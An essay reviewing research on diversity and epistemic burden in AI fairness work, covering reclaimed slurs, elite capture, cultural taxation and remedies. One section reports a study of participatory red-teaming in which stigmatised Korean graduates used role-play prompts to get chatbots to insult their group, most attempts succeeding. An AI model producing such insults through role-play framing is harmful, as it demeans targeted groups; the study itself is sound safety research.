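Members of a group often disagree with one another. In Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 21 people judged posts containing slurs that their own community has partly reclaimed, meaning that some members use them among themselves with pride or affection. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.06 among Black participants judging the n-word, 0.15 among LGBTQ+ participants judging the f-word and 0.21 among women judging the b-word.

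Some of this disagreement arose because it is hard to interpret a slur in a short post without knowing who wrote it. Some may have arisen because individuals are inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on such disagreements, cites a finding that raters of text contradict themselves about a quarter of the time. But interviews with seven of the 21 suggested that personal history mattered too. If a company asked one member whether to allow a post, it would get an honest answer that another member might well reject.

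Supporters of diverse teams can reply that a colleague does not have to represent anyone to raise a question. A deaf engineer who points out that a design assumes users can hear is right whether or not other deaf people share her tastes, and the team can confirm the problem by testing with deaf users. Whether she is representative matters more when she approves a design. Her colleagues then know only that one deaf person is happy with it, but they may be tempted to skip the test.

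### Who gets into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò raises a harder problem in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*. A freelance journalist named Helen offered to give him a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor community she had in mind. He writes that if he had, they probably would not have been on the phone together.

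Táíwò argues that schools, immigration rules and employers filter who reaches influential places, and that the people who get through tend to differ from the rest of their group in the ways that matter. If others then defer to them as the voice of the group, its most advantaged members gain control of its agenda, which he calls elite capture. He also denies that suffering reliably teaches anything, writing that "oppression is not a prep school". He adds that deference lets people avoid responsibility and leaves those they defer to carrying alone a burden that everyone should share.

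AI companies hire selectively, so an employee from an affected group may not share the experiences of others in it. A Black engineer with a doctorate can tell colleagues a good deal about being Black at a technology company, but perhaps little about being refused a loan because of where she lives. Chance and colleagues recruited their participants through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, organisations for people in the field, and did not claim that the sample was representative.

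Being well-off limits a practitioner's insight into some harms more than others. The police software wrongly matched Black women far more often than white people, and a Black woman's salary presumably does not change how it processes her face, so well-off members of the group can be good guides to that kind of error. They are much less reliable guides to harms that fall mainly on poor people, such as suspicion of certain neighbourhoods.

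Táíwò accepts that deferring to a person from the affected group who is in the room is often better than what happened before, and that this person may well know more than the others there. But he objects that deference does not change the room itself. He prefers the approach residents took in Flint, Michigan, after the city changed its water supply in 2014. They soon noticed that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad, but the state's environmental agency insisted it was safe. The residents found scientists with laboratories, handed out sample kits to their neighbours and proved the agency wrong. The city's emergency manager, who had overseen the change, was African American like many of the residents, but this had not protected them.

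Residents knew something was wrong, and scientists could show what. An AI company could copy this by paying rejected loan applicants to collect suspicious cases and giving them a statistician to test for a pattern. This would be slower than asking a colleague, and the company would have to let the group publish its findings.

### Hiring instead of testing

The evidence suggests that companies should usually put data first, but a company that hires a diverse team may feel that it has already dealt with fairness. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, representative data reduced bias more reliably than any advice, and about a third of the benefit came from engineers putting in more effort when they had good data. In the survey by Malik and colleagues, 87% of respondents said that diverse data reduces bias, but only 41% said their organisation audited its data for bias.

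Supporters of diverse hiring reply that somebody has to notice that the data is poor, as the team that added people with vitiligo did. This is a good reply, but people outside the affected groups can learn to notice too. *WeAudit* (2025) had ordinary users look for bias in systems that generate images. Of the 17 who answered a follow-up survey four months later, 15 said the exercise had changed their awareness of the harms AI could cause, and about half had since looked for such problems in their daily lives. People who had enjoyed the exercise were probably more likely to answer. But developers also thought of new kinds of harm after Nahar and colleagues showed them surprising stories, and few of those developers had been interested in fairness before.

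Tilton warns against the opposite belief, that people outside a group cannot understand its situation, because it gives them an excuse for not trying.

### Choosing a team and sharing out the work

A company has good reason to avoid teams whose members all have similar backgrounds. People on mixed teams seem less likely to make the same mistakes as each other, and they may ask questions that others would not think of. The size of these benefits is uncertain, but hiring from a wider pool costs little and is fair to applicants in any case.

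The evidence does not justify giving someone a fairness task because of their identity. Suppose a team of ten has one gay member and needs to test a content filter on posts about gay people. If the manager gives him the job because she expects a gay man to do it better, she is relying on a link between identity and skill that Cowgill and colleagues looked for and did not find. If she wants his opinion as a gay man, she will get one opinion from a group whose members disagree.

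She would do better to choose a trained tester and pay a panel of gay users to rate the posts. If 60% of gay users would find a post harmless, one chosen at random has a 40% chance of calling it harmful. A panel of 51 would have more than a 90% chance of a majority for "harmless", and the manager could also see that a large minority disagreed.

Some tasks do need particular knowledge, such as fluency in sign language or familiarity with a dialect. The manager can ask for that knowledge directly, since some people outside the group will have it and some members won't. Her gay colleague may still want to work on the filter. He should be as free as anyone else to take the job or turn it down, especially since such work can be very hard on people in his position.

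## The epistemic burden on practitioners from affected groups

A gay engineer may turn down the job of testing a content filter, but colleagues may still ask him whether a joke is offensive, why, and whether other gay people would agree. Some scholars call this an epistemic burden, the unpaid labour of explaining, proving or representing one's group's experience when more privileged people demand it and gain from it.

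### Research with campaigners against police violence

In *Getting Ourselves Together*, Pierre, Crooks and colleagues (2021) developed the idea of epistemic burden while criticising their own research. In 2014, after a police officer killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri, four of the five researchers began examining official records of killings by police in Los Angeles County. The records were out of date and disagreed about the victims' race, age and address. The researchers invited the public to help make sense of them, and more than 50 people came.

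Some local groups already had their own records, collected by going door to door and asking people what had happened. They wanted the public to listen, and to abolish the institutions responsible for the violence. They didn't want better official data, because they did not trust the government to act on it. The researchers kept focusing on the official figures. They later published articles about the project, won grants and improved their chances of academic jobs.

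In March 2020 two student researchers on a separate project interviewed an organiser from a youth group that had taken part in the earlier work. Families of people killed by the police led the group's work on police killings. The group had persuaded California to open reports of the killings to public records requests, and volunteers copied the reports into a database. Academics and journalists used the database without crediting the group, and wrote about the killings without naming the dead. The organiser called academia "inherently exploitative".

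Pierre and colleagues identified three kinds of burden in these cases. The last column of the table gives a possible example of each in an AI company.

| Burden | What happened in California | A possible equivalent at work |
|---|---|---|
| The work diverts people's energy | Organisers came to a university campus to educate staff and students | An engineer answers questions about racism instead of finishing a feature |
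| Listeners dismiss what they hear | Researchers gave official statistics more weight than the groups' own accounts | Colleagues ask for data, or call her too close to the subject |
| Others get the credit | Academics gained publications and grants | A manager presents her guidelines as the team's work |

The evidence comes from one interview and one event that the researchers organised themselves. The cases also do not fully match earlier accounts, which described listeners who respond with open hostility. Pierre and colleagues say they were never openly hostile and count their own neglect instead. The cases show how well-meaning people can impose the burden, but not how often they do.

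### The philosophy behind the idea

Pierre and colleagues drew heavily on Berenstain's *Epistemic Exploitation* (2016), which describes what happens when privileged people compel marginalised people to explain their own oppression. Who counts as privileged depends on the subject. A man is privileged when he demands that a woman explain sexism to him, but the same woman would be privileged if she demanded that a trans colleague explain prejudice against trans people.

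Berenstain gives the example of Amina, a Black woman who is out with a white acquaintance, Ben. A white woman touches Amina's hair, and Amina tells her not to. Ben asks Amina why she was so rude. If Amina explains, she has to do tiring work she did not choose. If she refuses, Ben may see her as an angry Black woman. Berenstain calls this a double bind.

An explanation may not satisfy the person who demanded it. In another example, a graduate student, Summer, says sexism affected her department's fellowships, and a male student, Dean, demands an explanation. She describes the committee's record and her own experience of harassment. He replies that she has misinterpreted what happened and resents not getting a fellowship. Dean has misunderstood the subject but presents his misunderstanding as a serious objection. If Summer does not answer, onlookers may think she has lost the argument, so his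 doubt creates more work for her.

Dean's reaction is also an example of what Fricker (2007) calls testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Fricker's other main idea is hermeneutical injustice, in which a society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of an experience. One of her examples is Carmita Wood, who left a job because of sexual harassment. When she claimed unemployment benefit, the form had no box for that, so she had to give "personal reasons".

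Pierre and colleagues use the second term more loosely, to describe privileged people asking others to teach them something they could have looked up. In practice, the people who experience a harm will probably have to help describe it if nobody has named it yet, but colleagues can read about it if the concept already exists, as Berenstain thinks it usually does.

Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, argues that giving a speaker too much credibility can be an injustice, whereas Fricker thought it generally helps the speaker. In one of Davis's examples, American pupils stuck on an algebra problem ask an Asian-American student nearby for help because they have heard that Asian Americans are good at maths. In another, during a seminar discussion of an article about Black males, the professor turns to the only person of colour in the room, a Black woman who may not have finished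 the article, and asks about her experience.

Davis calls this compulsory representation. The group welcomes the student only as a source of a particular kind of experience, and "anyone who looks like her would do". If she says little, she may feel she has let down everyone she is supposed to represent, but if she says a lot, the class may conclude that all Black people share one experience.

### What changes when the person is an employee

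Unlike the community groups, an engineer receives a salary, so her employer has already paid for any explaining she does during the working day. Explaining becomes unpaid labour when she does it on top of her other work, or when it takes time from the work that decides her rating. Her employer can also legitimately choose what she works on, whereas the researchers in Los Angeles had no such authority over the community groups, which had simply accepted an invitation.

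Employees are worse off in other ways. A campaign group can stop answering a professor's emails if it doesn't need the professor's help, but an engineer sees the same colleagues every day, and one of them may write her performance review. Berenstain does not think exploitation requires open threats, and a manager rarely needs to make one, because the risk of looking unhelpful is enough to put pressure on someone who might refuse.

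Colleagues explain things to one another all the time, so it is fair to challenge the broadest uses of the idea of exploitation. A company where nobody dared ask questions would be a bad place to work and to learn about fairness. But an employee explaining racism may lack advantages that a database expert has when answering questions about databases. The expert chose the subject, usually gets credit for knowing it, and does not have to prove that it exists. Explaining racism may also be painful.

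A useful test of whether a question is part of someone's job is whether colleagues would still ask it if the person had the same skills and a different identity. If a company hires a deaf linguist to work on sign language, questions about grammar are part of her job, but questions about how deaf people feel about a new advertising campaign probably are not.

### How the work reaches one person

The burden can start with a request to check something for offence. Suppose ten colleagues each ask the only Muslim engineer on their team one question a fortnight, and each question takes him 15 minutes to answer. Over a working year of 46 weeks, each colleague uses less than six hours of his time, but he spends 57.5 hours answering, or nearly a week and a half of work. Each request looks trivial because nobody else sees the total.

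People who answer questions well get more of them, and are then asked to teach. In the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, the woman of colour who wrote her company's crash course worked at a small start-up that advised clients on responsible AI. She considered herself the person on her engineering team who knew most about fairness, and colleagues asked her about concepts and about research papers that confused them.

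Her case fits the idea only in part. As far as the interview shows, colleagues came to her because of what she had studied, not because of her race. But her unpaid teaching matches the complaints about uncredited labour, and her race was part of her discomfort about lecturing colleagues. The study does not report why she felt uncomfortable. She may have expected colleagues to hear a personal grievance where they would have heard a professional opinion from someone else.

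Colleagues may then want proof. The virtual reality engineer Widder interviewed cited research when she asked for a choice of skin colours, and her team still refused. Proof is often hardest to get for small groups, because a test with 30 users gives only a rough estimate of the error rate for their group. When a team requires strong evidence before it acts, people from the groups with the least data will therefore have the most difficulty providing it.

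Finally, the same colleagues may decide that the person is biased, as when an executive took the East African advocate's presentation about customers as an accusation of racism. An employee can thus get too much credibility when a team wants a quick opinion on its product (the error Davis describes), and too little when her opinion would delay the launch (Fricker's).

The evidence from inside AI companies consists of a few such accounts, including the one Ayesha, a Black woman, gave to Ali and colleagues. No study has counted how many questions practitioners from affected groups answer, or compared them with colleagues in the same jobs. Each step is plausible and someone has described something like it, but no one has shown that the whole sequence is common.

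### Who ends up with the work

The problem has been documented for longer in universities. In 1994 the psychologist Amado Padilla used the term "cultural taxation" for the expectation that academics from ethnic minorities will represent their group on committees and show commitment to it, usually without reward. Berenstain cites later work on academics of colour who do more than their share of mentoring, committee work and informal counselling, often because students facing racism have few other people to turn to.

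This can happen without anyone being prejudiced. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, five of them Black, and holds 40 job interviews a year with panels of three. To be fair to applicants, it requires a Black engineer on every panel. The five Black engineers then sit on eight panels each, while the other 95 average fewer than one. The rule may well help applicants, but at three hours a panel it takes 24 hours a year from each Black engineer and about two and a half from each of the others.

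Economists have also tested who ends up doing tasks that everyone wants someone else to do. In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017) put people in groups of three and gave each group two minutes for someone to volunteer to press a button. If nobody pressed it, each person got $1. If someone did, that person got $1.25 and the others got $2. Everyone gained from having a volunteer, but each person earned more if the volunteer was someone else.

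In mixed groups, women volunteered about 48% more often than men. The difference disappeared in single-sex groups, so women do not simply like such tasks more, and the researchers concluded that people expect women to step forward. In another version, a fourth person could ask one member to volunteer. Women received 44% more requests than men and accepted 76% of them, compared with 51% for men. If both differences held in an office, women would take on about twice as many of these tasks as men through requests alone.

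The experiments suggest that when a manager asks "Can anyone help with this?", the people whom everyone expects to say yes often will. But the experiments were about gender, not race or disability, and pressing a button for a dollar is much less personal than explaining racism.

### Testing a chatbot for prejudice against oneself

Some companies may want affected people to do more than answer questions. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured what happened when people tried to make language models insult their own group. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find harmful behaviour. The participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term, and their graduates often face prejudice when they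 look for a job or a partner.

The researchers advertised on two online forums, warning that the study might involve offensive content, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants described their experience of the stereotype and filled in a questionnaire about symptoms of trauma. Seven had symptoms of hyperarousal, which can include disturbed sleep and constant watchfulness, so the researchers turned them away and told them where to find counselling. They chose 20 people and paid each $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours.

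After a short lesson, participants spent 45 minutes attacking a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He told the model to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then gossips about the tutor on the phone. Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

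They filled in the same psychological questionnaires before and after the attacks. In the table, the effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's changes, so 1 is a large effect.

| Measure | Change after 45 minutes | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for one's group | Fell | 0.47 |
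| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | – |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | – |

If the changes followed a bell curve, about six people in seven would have felt more distress afterwards. The fall in esteem for the group is less certain because it barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance and the researchers tested several measures.

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the model's insults instead of contesting them. Another said that because the model had learned from society at large, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Even a man whose attacks all failed was ashamed of having tried to make the model say that he was inferior.

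Yet most participants viewed the session positively and were willing to do it again. Fourteen wanted more than 45 minutes. Many had rarely found a safe place to talk about this prejudice, and they came to see their experience as a kind of expertise. They also felt less passive towards AI. One wanted schools to teach red-teaming so that children would not trust chatbots blindly.

The evidence is weaker for the gains than for the costs. The researchers used standard scales to measure distress and self-esteem, but learned about agency only from interviews straight after the task, conducted by the team that had just taught participants why red-teaming was useful. No outsiders did the same task, so nobody knows whether the participants found more prejudice than outsiders would have, or whether attacking a prejudice against someone else would have upset outsiders as much. The researchers did not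 check later whether the distress or the new confidence lasted.

The costs could also be higher at work. The participants had volunteered, knew the risks and could stop at any time with full pay, and a researcher trained in counselling watched for signs of distress. An employee whose manager schedules the same task every week may have none of these protections.

### What might lighten the burden

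There is little direct evidence on which remedies work, but some follow closely from what makes the burden wrong. Berenstain accepts that people can freely choose to explain their oppression, and even offer to do so regularly, provided they aren't acting out of fear of what will happen if they refuse. A company could send requests for these explanations to somebody outside the management line, who keeps a list of willing people and never tells managers who is missing from it. An open call for volunteers would be simpler, but the button experiments suggest the usual people would volunteer. A rota is fairer for any task that does not need personal experience, such as taking notes at a fairness review or running a test someone else has designed.

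Pierre and colleagues recommend that researchers budget for payments to community groups in their grant applications, and name organisers in articles or make them co-authors. A company can similarly reduce an employee's other targets to allow for the hours she spends on fairness work, and put her name on the guidelines she wrote. Naming people matters because, as Davis describes in *On Epistemic Appropriation* (2018), powerful people can benefit from ideas that have become detached from the marginalised people who developed them.

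Paying a company's only trans engineer for each consultation has a drawback, because colleagues may then feel freer to ask. Over time everybody could come to see her as the trans expert, and managers might stop considering her for other work. Davis cites research showing that mentors and peers often discourage people from interests that do not fit a flattering stereotype of their group. Limiting these consultations to a set number of hours would help, and so would making sure that promotion panels judge her on the job she was hired to do.

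Asking practitioners from affected groups fewer questions would reduce the burden on them. Before approaching anyone, researchers should do what Pierre and colleagues call "organizing ourselves", which means working out who will gain from a project, what it will demand of other people and whether to do it at all. In a product team, an engineer could spend an hour reading published research, draft a list of tests and only then ask a colleague who has agreed to help whether the list leaves out anything obvious. The colleague would spend five minutes checking the list instead of an hour explaining why the subject matters.

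Teams can build this knowledge in other ways. According to *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), several teams met to imagine everything that could go wrong with their products. A few included fairness quizzes in job interviews to find applicants who were good at spotting bias.

People outside the affected group could also do more of the teaching. Berenstain argues that Dean would have been more likely to believe another man who said the same things as Summer. The example is hypothetical, but a company loses little by trying this approach. The main risk is that outsiders get the facts wrong or take the credit, so they should say whose work they are using.

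When the work itself is upsetting, a company can spread the exposure. People outside the affected group could run the hundreds of routine attacks on a chatbot, and willing members of the group could judge a small sample of the doubtful replies. Kim and colleagues recommend teaching testers beforehand how models come to produce prejudice, so that testers give less authority to a fluent insult. They also want companies to count a good answer from the model as a success, because participants in their own study succeeded only when the model insulted them. They used several safeguards at once, including short sessions and a breathing exercise, so they could not tell which ones helped.

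### Paying outsiders instead

Companies can also spare employees by hiring people who give this kind of advice professionally. Google has done this since 2019 through a panel described in *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023). Its members came from universities, charities and research organisations, and worked on subjects such as education, law, disability and criminal justice. Google paid them and reviewed the rates as market conditions changed. Product teams showed the panel how a system worked and what failures they knew of, then asked what else could go wrong.

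Some teams wanted the panel to approve methods for estimating users' demographic groups, so that they could test products for gaps between groups. Members replied that the deeper problem was whether people could trust a large technology company with such data at all. An employee might find that hard to tell her managers. It was presumably easier for panel members, who depended on Google for a fee but not for a career.

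This arrangement avoids much of what Berenstain objects to, because the members agreed to the work and were paid for it. Several also co-wrote the paper, so they got public credit. But the panel had no veto over products and was not a formal part of Google's process for approving them. The paper lists changes that teams may make after a session, such as collecting more diverse data or abandoning a harmful use, but gives no detailed example of a product that changed. Google staff and panel members wrote the paper together, so it is not an independent assessment.

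A panel of professors and research directors is also open to Táíwò's objection about who gets into influential rooms. It can take over a review of an image generator, but because it meets only occasionally, it cannot help the engineer whose colleagues turn to her whenever someone mentions race in a meeting. Her manager has to stop that, for instance by answering first or by putting the question to the whole team.

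### When asking burdens people and not asking excludes them

A manager who wants to spare colleagues from affected groups this burden may stop consulting them. That can be just as unfair, because it leaves decisions to the people with least to lose. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) argues that the people whom AI systems harm most are better placed to recognise that harm, and that any solution should start from them.

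Refusing to take part can also cause harm. An essay on the blog Philosophie InDebate uses the term "epistemic extortion" for cases in which an institution will go ahead with a project that affects a community whether or not its members take part. The essay concentrates on trans people. Suppose a company is about to release software that guesses users' gender from their faces, and asks its one trans employee to advise. If she agrees, she does painful work on a product she may think should not exist. If she refuses, the company releases it without her advice, and other trans people may suffer for it.

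Much of the difficulty comes from treating requests for information like requests for a view on what the company should do. Most everyday questions are requests for information, such as why a word is offensive, and colleagues can find the answers elsewhere without excluding anyone. When the question is what the company should do, affected practitioners have a claim to be heard, which colleagues cannot meet by reading. A company can cut requests to teach almost to nothing while giving these practitioners more chances to make decisions.

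The offer has to include the chance to say that the company should not build the product. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) describes the long-established principle in American research ethics that a study should share its burdens and benefits fairly. Developers often seek pictures of people from racial minorities to make image recognition less biased, but the same improvement can help police watch those communities. A Black engineer might reasonably refuse to help make a face search more accurate for Black faces if she objects to the search itself. Asking her only how to improve it would repeat the mistake the researchers made in Los Angeles, where they offered better data to people who wanted something else.

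Refusal has to do little harm to the group as well as to the individual. If the trans employee declines, the company could pay a panel of trans people to advise instead, and delay the release until it has heard from them. That takes time and money, and small firms may struggle to afford it. It also won't remove the employee's sense of duty. Ayesha felt she had to speak up about harms in parts of the company that were not her responsibility. A better procedure would probably not have stopped her, though it might have given her someone to hand the problem to.

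Protecting people can also exclude them. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who may have known a great deal about the prejudice the study was looking for. This was probably right, since the task was to provoke insults for 45 minutes. A company in the same position could still ask such people whether it should release the chatbot and what the chatbot should refuse to say, without making them read insults.
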